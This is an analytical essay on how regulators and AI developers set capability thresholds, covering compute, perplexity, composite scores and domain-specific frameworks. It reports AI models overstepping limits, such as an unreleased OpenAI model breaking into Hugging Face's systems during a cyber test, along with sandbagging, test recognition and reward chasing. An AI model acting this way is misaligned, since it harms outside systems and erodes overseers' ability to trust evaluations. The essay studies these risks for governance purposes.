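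After Anthropic gave selected companies access to Mythos Preview, 21 organizations reported 142% more serious flaws in April than the 2025 average, and 262% more in May. But the companies were also spending far more on the search, with up to $100 million in credits from Anthropic. The security startup AISLE found that some small open models could recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had presented as examples. In curl, a heavily checked software library that developers had already examined with other AI tools, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

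For this model, a single cyber score mainly reflects exploit writing. A regulator worried about criminals who can't find new flaws themselves would want separate scores for finding flaws and writing exploits, because a model could be far ahead in one and ordinary in the other.

A model's cyber ability can also change between stages of training. An early version of Mythos Preview was about as good as GPT-5.5 at cyber tasks, but the version that companies received in April was much better. Some skeptics who thought Anthropic was exaggerating had relied on results from the early version.

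### Specialized models and filtered training data

Specialized models are the clearest exception to general rules about composite scores. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo played the board game Go better than any person but could do nothing else. Today's specialized models, such as OpenAI's Codex models for programming, are usually closer to general-purpose models.

The general ECI includes so few cybersecurity tests that it would probably miss a model that specializes in cybersecurity. If a developer trained a general model further on attacks, its ECI would hardly change unless the new skill also helped with programming or the extra training damaged other abilities. The Cyber ECI would show the improvement, but only after someone had tested the new version on cyber benchmarks.

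Filtering training data could create the opposite profile. Suppose a developer removes detailed virology from the data, and the model's score on a biology benchmark falls from 80% to 44%. If the composite is an average of twelve benchmarks, only one of them in biology, it falls by three points. By comparison, GPT-6 Astra loses 14 Index points when its effort setting is lowered from maximum to low. The composite would make the filtered model look nearly as dangerous as the original, although it knows far less about viruses.

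A low biology score would not necessarily mean the model is safe. A search tool might supply the missing facts, and anyone with access to the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) could try to train the model on them. To find out whether filtering has reduced the danger, evaluators therefore have to test the model with the tools and extra training that a determined user could obtain.

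## Thresholds that use one number

Regulators can't fully profile the capabilities of every model, so most rules start with one number to identify which models need a closer look. Laws use training compute. OpenAI has proposed perplexity for a voluntary agreement between laboratories, and a composite score such as the ECI is another option. The three numbers describe different stages of a model's development, and each leaves something out.

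| Number | What it measures | When a developer can first know it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Operations spent on training | Before training starts | How efficiently the developer used them, and any computation spent on answering |
| Perplexity | Prediction of unseen text | During pretraining | Gains from reinforcement learning, tools and longer reasoning |
| Composite score | Results on a set of benchmarks | After training | Abilities that no benchmark in the set tests |

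### Training compute in law

For a standard language model, a simple formula gives a good estimate of pretraining compute:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, on about 15.6 trillion tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads in training. That token count and the model's 405 billion parameters give a training compute of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ and below California's of 10²⁶.

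The EU's AI Act has basic rules for all general-purpose models and stricter ones for models with "systemic risk". Providers of the latter must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The legal test is whether a model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Compute enters only as a presumption, in Article 51, and the procedure around it leaves room for argument:

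1. A provider whose model passes 10²⁵ FLOP must notify the European Commission within two weeks, or within two weeks of learning that the model will pass it. The total includes pretraining, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data.
2. The provider can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk despite its compute. If the Commission rejects the argument, the stricter rules apply.
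3. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists. The criteria include the model's size, its training data, its benchmark results, its autonomy, the tools it can use and how many people and businesses use it.
4. A provider can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months.

The number therefore mainly determines who bears the burden of proof. A provider whose model is above it must show that the model is harmless enough to be exempt from the rules, while the Commission must show that a model below it should be covered. The Commission can also change the number without new legislation. The duties under these rules have applied since August 2025, and the Act set August 2026 as the date when the Commission could start enforcing them.

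California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies more heavily on the number of training operations. It defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The law has no procedure for a developer to rebut the classification or for the state to add a model that falls below the line. Among frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties, such as publishing a framework for managing catastrophic risks. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions.

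New York's RAISE Act also uses 10²⁶, as does a federal bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. The White House accord of September 2026, by contrast, consists of voluntary commitments that apply to the developers who sign it.

### How compute and ability come apart

Compute was a reasonable choice when legislators made it. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that progress then came mostly from larger pretraining runs, which need scarce chips and a lot of energy. Regulators could see who was buying both. They could also roughly predict the results of the next run from scaling laws, the regular relation between the size of a run and the quality of the resulting model.

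Several developments have since weakened that relation. One is reasoning at run time, which uses computation that doesn't count as training. A model uses about two operations per parameter for each token it produces, so an answer with 20,000 tokens of reasoning takes twenty times as much computation as one with 1,000. GPT-6 Astra scores 14 points higher on the Intelligence Index at maximum effort than at low effort, with the same training compute.

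Reinforcement learning counts under both laws, but its results are harder to predict from the number of operations. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes a shift from scaling up pretraining, which had brought little progress apart from GPT-4.5, to reinforcement learning, which produced large gains in mathematics and programming. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* places a general speed-up at about the same time. It can't separate the effects of reinforcement learning, reasoning tokens and extra computation at run time, because all three arrived within a few months. The only metric that didn't speed up came from WeirdML V2, which gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, so the gains seem to depend partly on the attempts and tools a model is allowed.

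Distillation, in which a small model is trained on a larger one's answers, opens a wider gap. Suppose a developer trains a 30-billion-parameter model on 5 trillion tokens, which takes 9 × 10²³ FLOP. If 100 billion of those tokens come from a teacher with 200 billion parameters, generating them adds only 4 × 10²² FLOP. The total is less than a tenth of the EU threshold, even if the teacher took 10²⁶ FLOP to train. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 did cover models distilled from a frontier model, if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute.

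Training methods also become more efficient. If the compute needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year, what took 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 10²⁵ two years later. A fixed threshold then becomes laxer every year.

In December 2026, Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier, and that many had used far less. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that the figure includes reinforcement learning. A reply there points out that the statement covers "most" models, so the largest ones may still exceed 10²⁶ FLOP. Kaplan thinks a developer might in future stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ FLOP in a single training run, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology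 outlet 机器之心. The developer would still need compute for experiments and synthetic data, but a threshold for single runs would not count it.

IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic has recommended a lower threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs for large developers since June 2026. McCandlish expects this to newly cover more of Anthropic's models than of most competitors', because the company believes it trains more efficiently. He also wants rules to account for what models can do and how fast AI is accelerating research.

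A lower threshold would cover the omitted models, but it would also cover many weaker ones. One of these would be Llama 3.1 405B, which is more than two years old and was trained with 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If some recent Claude models used a similar amount of compute, no compute threshold could separate them from Llama. The revenue test reduces the problem for small companies, but it doesn't identify which of a large company's models are dangerous.

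### Perplexity as a shared limit

Perplexity is closer to ability than compute is, because it measures what pretraining achieved, whatever the cost. Evaluators give the model text that it has not seen and record the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next. The average loss, or log-perplexity, is

loss = −(1/n) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)

If a model gives four successive tokens probabilities of 50%, 25%, 80% and 10%, its loss is 1.15. Its perplexity is e^1.15, or 3.2, so the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 3.2 equally likely tokens.

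Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that intelligence in AI comes from training a model to predict text well, and that most techniques for building AI only harness that intelligence. He published OpenAI's own scores so that other laboratories could compare theirs. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics. If these losses use natural logarithms, the geometric mean of the probability assigned to the correct next token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the last model.

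Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at losses of 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes his proposal that developers not cross the first common limit until they have reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning.

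Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, made this a company position on November 30. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they want limits on how far AI may exceed people, which could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. A developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit. They call perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ". They did not propose a value for the first limit, name anyone to check compliance or describe a penalty.

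Perplexity is only loosely comparable to IQ because it comes from a single task, text prediction. Its value as a general measure depends on how well performance on that task predicts performance on others. In Burnell's small sample of early models, the correlation between text prediction and reasoning was only about .22.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight lines to OpenAI's scores. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. OpenAI's unreleased November model scored 0.732. Getting from there to 0.70, the top of Pachocki's window, would take about two and a half months at the newer pace and almost a year and a half at the older one, so anyone negotiating a limit would want to know which pace to plan for.

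*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a forum post, suggests that OpenAI struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of ordinary research progress within a few months. If so, the steep line reflects a company catching up and should flatten again. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artifact. Mowshowitz doubts it but notes that OpenAI had little held-out data. That data also came from OpenAI's own code, and newer models train more on code.

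The ECI shows no speed-up of similar size over the same period. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR hypothesizes in a research note of December 5 that one reason is that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. Whatever the cause, a given fall in loss evidently doesn't produce a fixed gain in benchmark performance, so negotiators who set a limit by extrapolating one from the other could set it far too high or too low.

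Loss per token is also hard to compare across laboratories, because each company splits text into tokens in its own way. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 120 each. If one divides the passage into 150 tokens and the other into 200, their losses per token are 0.8 and 0.6. Davidmanheim argues that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which would make them look closer to any common limit. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens solves this problem, but the laboratories would still have to agree on a text that none of their models had seen.

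### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. His data support his first objection to a loss-based limit, which is that loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning. The table uses the scores that 机器之心 took from his charts. The capability index is Anthropic's in-house version of the ECI.

| Model | Loss | Capability index |
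|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the 22-point gain between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning. Similarly, three successive Claude Sonnet models all had losses of 0.279, but their index scores rose from 130 to 140.5. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses although they came out almost three years apart.

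Over a longer range, lower loss does go with greater ability. Anthropic's best internal model in November had a loss of 0.225 and an index score of 186.3, against 0.279 and 130 for the first of those Sonnet models. But almost any measure of progress looks good over a wide range, as with benchmarks that span many years. A limit has to work on models that are close together. In August 2026, Anthropic had an internal model with a lower loss than Opus 5.5 (0.238 against 0.243) but a slightly lower index score (175.8 against 177.4).

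In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under a limit, using 19 open reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. He predicted each model's ECI from its release date and its base model's perplexity, adjusted for differences in tokens. At a fixed perplexity, ECI rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52% of the 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall (95% interval 35% to 75%). The ratio was much the same whether he measured perplexity on code, web pages or other text, which makes it less likely that OpenAI's choice of code distorted its curve.

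If the same ratio held for the leading laboratories, a cap on perplexity would roughly halve the pace of progress. There are reasons to expect a smaller slowdown. Ivanov's models were all reasoning models, so his data begin after the jump from GPT-4o to o3, which took about eleven months and added 22 points with almost no change in loss. The developers he studied also faced no cap, and if one closed off pretraining, they would presumably put more money and talent into other methods. But reinforcement learning may run out of easy gains if the base model never improves. Ivanov is unsure whether his result transfers.

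Kaplan also objects that developers could manipulate the loss. They could change how the learning rate declines at the end of pretraining, add a second training objective, or switch to a method that doesn't predict tokens in order. Each could worsen the measured loss without making the finished product worse. Ivanov gives the extreme case of a model that never produces the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite because it gives some real text a probability of zero, but it could be extremely capable. Customers don't pay for low loss, so a company would lose almost nothing by making it look worse. Outside evaluators with access to the training process would catch crude tricks, but they would have more trouble detecting manipulation through a technical choice that has a plausible research motive.

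Finally, Kaplan thinks a cap would push laboratories toward smaller base models with very intensive reinforcement learning, which he considers more dangerous. Anthropic runs thousands of training environments, and a badly designed reward in just one can teach a model to chase scores. As evidence, he cites an automated audit of four models that went through later training at the same time, in which larger base models had lower (better) misalignment ratings: 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2.

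The pattern is weak because it rests on four models from one company, and Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary. Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognize that it was being tested, so its good rating may partly reflect good behavior under observation. OpenAI's main worry is the reverse of Kaplan's. As loss falls, models can do more without writing out their reasoning, which leaves overseers less to read. Kaplan accepts this but expects monitoring models to improve as well. Neither company has published a comparison that would show which risk is greater.

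### Composite scores as a trigger

A composite score measures the finished model, so it reflects the effects of reinforcement learning, distillation and more efficient training. EU law would need no new principle to use one. Article 51 already says that regulators should assess high-impact capabilities with suitable technical tools, "including indicators and benchmarks", and the Commission may add benchmarks to the compute threshold. The legal question is whether a model matches the most advanced ones, and a composite score would address it more directly than a count of operations does.

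Kaplan also prefers composites to loss for this purpose. He proposes keeping loss as an early warning and adding a composite such as the ECI, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up AI research. He argues that a composite is harder to manipulate because a developer that wants a low score has to make its product worse or lie. But he underrates how easily a developer can test a model at low effort or without its usual tools, then sell it with higher effort and those tools available. Kaplan's own charts show Claude models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in their public one. A legal trigger would have to prescribe the settings and let an outsider run the tests.

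Legislators would also have to choose between a fixed threshold and one that moves with the frontier. The EU's definition suggests a moving threshold, such as one set ten points below the best model. Ivanov cites Epoch AI's estimate that the frontier rises by 16.6 ECI points a year. At that rate, a model that leads the field at release would fall below the threshold after about seven months, even though it would be no less dangerous. A fixed threshold avoids this problem, but it will cover more and more models from small developers as training gets cheaper.

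Close cases need a rule as well. With a fixed threshold of 170 on Anthropic's index, Fable 5 would not have been covered at 169.9, although the difference is far too small to be meaningful. A statute could instead apply the threshold to the upper end of a model's margin of error. A model with few published results has a wide margin, so it would be more likely to be covered, which would give its developer a reason to run more tests. The statute would also need to specify the version of the index or appoint someone to convert the threshold after each update.

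The main disadvantage of a composite score is that it exists only after training, and often after the developer has begun to use the model internally. Anthropic's November model was already the strongest deployed inside the company while the public had access only to Fable 5.2, which scores 6.9 points lower. A duty that begins with public benchmark results would come too late for dangers that arise inside a laboratory, such as theft of the model or its use to speed up AI research.

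### The case for one number

Compute is the strongest candidate for a single-number threshold where early notice matters. Before training starts, a developer can estimate the compute it will use by multiplication from the planned number of parameters and tokens. A regulator can then ask for tighter security and a testing plan while there is still time to prepare. A serious test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon needs scarce experts and can't begin until the model exists.

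A single number also leaves less to argue about. In a domain test, the developer and the regulator can disagree over the tasks, the tools, the number of attempts and how hard the evaluators tried. A 20% error in a compute estimate changes the result only if the model is close to the threshold. Rival companies need this clarity even more than regulators do. Altman and Brockman argue that cautious laboratories will fall behind without shared rules, and say that pausing work on its most capable models in September put OpenAI at a real competitive disadvantage. A company is more likely to hold back if it can verify that its competitors are doing the same.

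Models' growing ability to recognize tests strengthens the argument, because it makes good behavior in an evaluation harder to interpret. Pachocki expects this ability to keep increasing. Training compute, by contrast, comes from records that the model doesn't control, and perplexity is available before reinforcement learning, the stage that Kaplan associates with score-seeking.

The best argument concerns dangers that nobody has listed. Separate tests for cyberattacks and biological weapons can't detect a third threat that their designers never imagined. A general measure might, because abilities tend to rise together. The mean correlation between benchmarks in Zhu's data was .79. Treating that as an ordinary correlation, a new ability that was related to twelve such benchmarks as closely as they are to one another would correlate with their average at

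√12 × .79 / √(1 + 11 × .79) = .88

A regulator who had never heard of this ability would still have a good idea, from the benchmark average, of which models were likely to have it. If the new ability correlated at only .40 with each benchmark, its correlation with the average would be .45, and the average would be a poor predictor of which models had it.

Even a good general measure doesn't indicate what the new danger is. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. But a regulator doesn't need that prediction to decide when to look more closely. A number can be useful if it prompts a broad search for new abilities, and a false alarm then leads to an unnecessary round of testing rather than a ban.

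## Thresholds set separately for each dangerous capability

A domain-specific threshold is meant to measure one danger directly. It starts from a threat scenario, which describes who might cause the harm and how an AI model would help. The capability level is what the model would need to be able to do to give that help. Tests indicate whether the model has reached that level, and a safety margin allows for errors in the tests. Reaching the level triggers safeguards, such as tighter security or limits on who can use the model.

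### Biological weapons, step by step

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a separate threshold for a capability only if researchers can measure it and it could plausibly lead to severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm must also be one that nobody could have caused in the same way with the tools of 2021, and it must be either immediate or impossible to stop once it begins.

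In the main biological scenario, terrorists without expert training make a known weapon. A model reaches the "High" level if it gives people with a basic technical background meaningful help in doing this, compared with the tools of 2021. It reaches the "Critical" level if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can engineer or synthesize a threat from start to finish without human help once connected to laboratory equipment.

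OpenAI's tests cover five stages of making a biological weapon: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. Testing them separately is sensible because an attacker has to succeed at every stage. Suppose a novice has an 80% chance of passing each of four stages but only a 10% chance at the fifth, and the chances are independent. The overall chance is 0.1 × 0.8⁴, or about 4%. If a model raises the chance at the fifth stage to 60%, the overall chance rises to about 25%, roughly six times as high. The average over the five stages rises only from 66% to 76%.

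Every covered model takes automated tests. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score OpenAI chose in advance as a sign that the model may have reached the level. An internal panel, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the results. It can decide whether the model has reached the level, or ask for slower and more expensive evidence, such as attempts by experts to misuse the model or studies in a real laboratory.

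*Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes some newer biology tests. In one, the model predicts the results of 21 experiments that seven academics have not yet made public, so it can't have learned the answers in training. In another, it must modify the DNA of three harmless organisms in a simulated laboratory and plan how to check the results. Both tests are exploratory and seem more relevant to the Critical level, which concerns new threats and automated laboratory work, than to the High level.

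The framework has no numerical safety margin. Instead, OpenAI tests under conditions that favor a high score, using the most capable settings, the best available supporting software and a version of the model that hardly ever refuses. It treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do. It also starts work on safeguards when a model seems likely to cross a level, before any formal decision.

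A regulator could express the margin as a number. Suppose experts consider a model dangerous at a score of 60%, better software could add 10 points after release, and further training usually adds 8 points before the next round of tests. The safeguards should then apply from 42%.

At the High level, OpenAI requires security controls during development and protection against misuse before release. At the Critical level, it must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows why safeguards need to be tested separately from capabilities. SecureBio, an outside biosecurity group, tested several versions of the model, including one without any biological safeguards, and found no distinct jump in biological ability. But when OpenAI switched off the separate filters for dangerous biology, an early version rarely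 refused requests for help evading biosecurity screening. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused all of them. Versions with the full production safeguards had refused throughout.

### What the current frameworks cover

Google DeepMind and Anthropic have their own frameworks. In the EU, developers of models with systemic risk can sign the safety and security chapter of the general-purpose AI code of practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the AI Act.

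| Framework | Domains | What sets off tests or a new risk analysis |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2 | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattack; AI self-improvement | A new frontier model, an agent that substantially extends the frontier, a major change in access, or an unexpected jump in a smaller update |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | Biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattack; harmful manipulation; automated AI research and misalignment | Early-warning tests of frontier models |
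| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Known chemical and biological weapons; new ones; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | A regular report every three to six months, or the release of a significantly more capable model |
| EU code | Biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattack; harmful manipulation; loss of control | Classification as a model with systemic risk, which EU law presumes above 10²⁵ FLOP |

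Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is built around Critical Capability Levels, at which a model without further safeguards could enable severe harm. *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3 for AI Risks* lists the previous version's five domains. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the April 2026 update merged two of them, AI research and misalignment (a model pursuing goals that its developers did not intend). It also added Tracked Capability Levels in some domains. Google DeepMind (2025) applies some safeguards before a model reaches a critical level, which also builds in a margin.

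Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) differs most from the others. Its threshold for known weapons is close to OpenAI's High level, but a model crosses its threshold for new ones if a well-funded team could use it in place of one of the few hundred leading specialists the team would otherwise need to recruit. The policy has no threshold for cyberattack, even though Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was ahead of the trend in that domain. Anthropic can still test and restrict a model's cyber abilities, but this policy doesn't define a level at which it must.

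The policy also no longer ties each level to a fixed set of safeguards. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original version committed Anthropic to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. The current version separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Under the industry-wide recommendations, developers should make a strong argument that their models are safe, because Anthropic can't yet specify in advance which tests would settle the question. This avoids rules that soon become obsolete but makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether a company has broken its own policy.

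Manipulation appears in Google DeepMind's framework and the EU code, but OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in 2025, partly because it didn't fit the company's definition of severe harm. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it uses to meet its legal obligations, has the same four domains as the EU code, including manipulation. A domain missing from a company's best-known framework can therefore still be subject to assessment under another.

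### General measures inside domain rules

A measure of general capability often determines which models get the domain tests. The EU does this most openly, since its compute presumption largely determines which models the code's safety chapter covers. Developers who sign the code also plan lighter tests during development, at points they may define by training compute, among other things.

OpenAI's safety rules cover every frontier model it plans to release, as well as distilled models and small updates that turn out unexpectedly strong. A distilled model ordinarily needs no extra safety measures if its parent model was below the High level. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the company also required a new monitoring system for reinforcement learning on models "at Sol capability and above". A general comparison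 with GPT-5.6 Sol triggers this safeguard directly.

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is partly a general measure too. A model meets it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also met if overall AI capabilities advance at twice the expected rate and automation is a plausible main cause. Anthropic gives the example of a field in which computation and better methods together normally provide the equivalent of nine times as much compute each year. Doubling that rate would fit two years of progress into one, equivalent to about 81 times as much compute.

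In practice, the choice is therefore often how to combine a single-score threshold with separate thresholds for each capability. The combination can miss a model that improves in one domain without looking stronger overall. OpenAI's framework covers any deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a given capability level, which should include a specialized cyber model, but someone at the company has to suspect the improvement before testing starts.

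### Models that crossed one level and not another

OpenAI's ratings show its models moving through the levels at different speeds in biology and cyber. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says that its models were approaching the High level in biology in June 2025. The company first treated a released model as High in cyber in February 2026. Seven months later, it rated GPT-6 Astra Critical in cyber, which put cyber ahead of biology.

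The table's ratings come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) and, for the GPT-6.2 models, from *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which quotes them from OpenAI.

| Models | Date | Cyber | Biology and chemistry | AI self-improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | July 2026 | High | High | Below High |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | November 2026 | Critical | High | Below High |
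| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | Critical | High | High |

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports the same split between the two newest models. GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model OpenAI released at the High level in self-improvement, so GPT-6 Astra must have been rated lower in that category while it was already rated Critical in cyber.

These ratings are coarse. Luna, the fastest and cheapest GPT-5.6 model, has the same three ratings as the flagship, although the two presumably differ in all three abilities. The ratings also have no common scale across domains, so a Critical rating in cyber and a High rating in biology shows only that OpenAI considers different safeguards necessary.

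A single score could have separated the two GPT-6.2 models, since Astra is five points ahead of Sol on the Intelligence Index. Such a score would have been less useful for recognizing GPT-6 Astra's cyber ability. For example, the Michael Dukakis Institute reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam with tools, below Claude Fable 5.1 (65.0%) and Claude Opus 5 (63.6%).

On August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra. In response, it paused work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and began monitoring all of its agentic uses for risky actions. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating on September 1. By then, the model had found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that escaped the browser's protections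 and ran commands on the host computer. It had also gone from an ordinary user account to full control of a hardened operating system.

Waiting for that proof would have left the model under weaker controls for 25 more days. Acting on doubt leads to stricter controls than necessary if the doubt is unfounded, but it seems the right default for severe harms, especially since failing to complete an attack is weak evidence that a model can't. A model with a true success rate of 26% would fail ten independent attempts in a row about one time in twenty.

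### Cost and saturated tests

Testing for dangerous capabilities in each domain takes experts, laboratories and time. Suppose 5% of novices can complete a laboratory task with the tools available in 2021, and 15% can do so with a model's help. A trial would need roughly 140 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Few developers could repeat such a trial for every release. OpenAI therefore relies on automated tests and reserves deeper studies for doubtful cases. Anthropic may analyze similar models together.

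Safeguards are an even greater burden. According to Constantin, OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to the computation needed and is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes. The company also paused two weeks of reinforcement learning and held back its largest planned run until August 28. The safeguards sometimes interrupt users' legitimate work, including cyber defense. These burdens are a reason to test domains separately, since a developer can then limit the strictest controls to the abilities that require them.

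Tests can also do damage. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, and that Anthropic found evidence of its own models breaching real systems during evaluations. The OpenAI incident happened while agents were running ExploitGym, which tests the ability that a cyber threshold is supposed to measure. Developers can isolate the test environment, and OpenAI has since done so more strictly, but the tests become more dangerous as models improve.

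Meanwhile, tests stop being informative once a model gets a perfect score. GPT-6 Astra did so on ExploitBench, so the test could not measure the limit of its ability. OpenAI's newer version of the test contains 20 serious flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws while solving it. With only 20 flaws, each is worth five percentage points, so scores are coarse, and this version will also become too easy to be informative.

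A saturated test can still show that a model has reached a capability level if the tasks are hard enough to represent the threat, but it can't show whether the model has reached the next one. To decide that, OpenAI used expert assessments of Astra, which are closer to real attacks than a benchmark but harder for others to repeat.

### Results that depend on the tester

Whether a model looks dangerous can depend on the number of attempts as well as on settings and tools. If a model completes an attack in 5% of attempts, a tester who tries once will probably see it fail, while an attacker who can try 50 times has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. Only seven of the twelve policies that METR compared covered elicitation, the work of bringing out a model's full ability.

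OpenAI's framework calls for training the model further during tests if the company plans to release the weights, since outsiders could then do the same. No amount of testing can prove that there isn't a better way to elicit a capability, but a developer can report how much effort it put into elicitation and whether scores were still rising when it stopped. If they were, the safety margin should be wider.

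### Models that recognize tests

*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend. This makes good results on such evaluations harder to trust.

Awareness of being tested matters less for many capability tests. A model may behave well because it suspects a test, but suspicion doesn't enable it to write a working exploit, so a model that succeeds has the ability. Awareness is a problem for capability tests mainly when a model deliberately does badly, which researchers call sandbagging. It is therefore a reason to doubt a finding that a model is below a threshold, but hardly any reason to doubt a finding that it has crossed one.

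OpenAI's framework calls for methods that overcome sandbagging or, failing that, a cautious upper estimate of what the model could have scored. Sandbagging is a real concern for regulators, although nobody has shown that it affected a particular rating. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing evaluations than GPT-6 Astra did, and its results on the biology tests for the High level were slightly lower. Mowshowitz worries about sandbagging here, but mostly because he worries about it in general. Changed training priorities could also explain the drop.

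Safeguards are more exposed than capability ratings because testing whether a model refuses a dangerous request measures its behavior. OpenAI's test of whether a model attacks systems outside its permitted target also measures behavior. The same applies to Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI. Anthropic expects that developers can at first argue that a model can't carry out serious sabotage, but that as models improve, developers will have to rely more on evidence of how models behave.

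### Dangers without a test

Domain thresholds leave out dangers that nobody has imagined, as well as some that developers already know about. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a category for further research, because companies can't fully study them without classified information. The category also includes a model's ability to copy itself and acquire resources, and its ability to undermine its safeguards. Nothing in this category has High or Critical levels of its own.

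The EU code partly remedies this by requiring developers to assess the four listed domains and also look for other systemic risks that their models could create. But someone still has to think of a danger, describe how it would happen and find a way to measure it.

### Developers who assess themselves

Under all three company frameworks, the developer chooses the tests, interprets the results and decides whether its safeguards are good enough. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, which executives can reject, and a board committee provides oversight. The paper *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticizes DeepMind's framework for relying on internal judgment with little outside accountability.

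An honest developer can get this wrong. OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face, because it had underestimated what the model could do. Commercial pressure adds to the problem. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that in July 2026 the company disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists.

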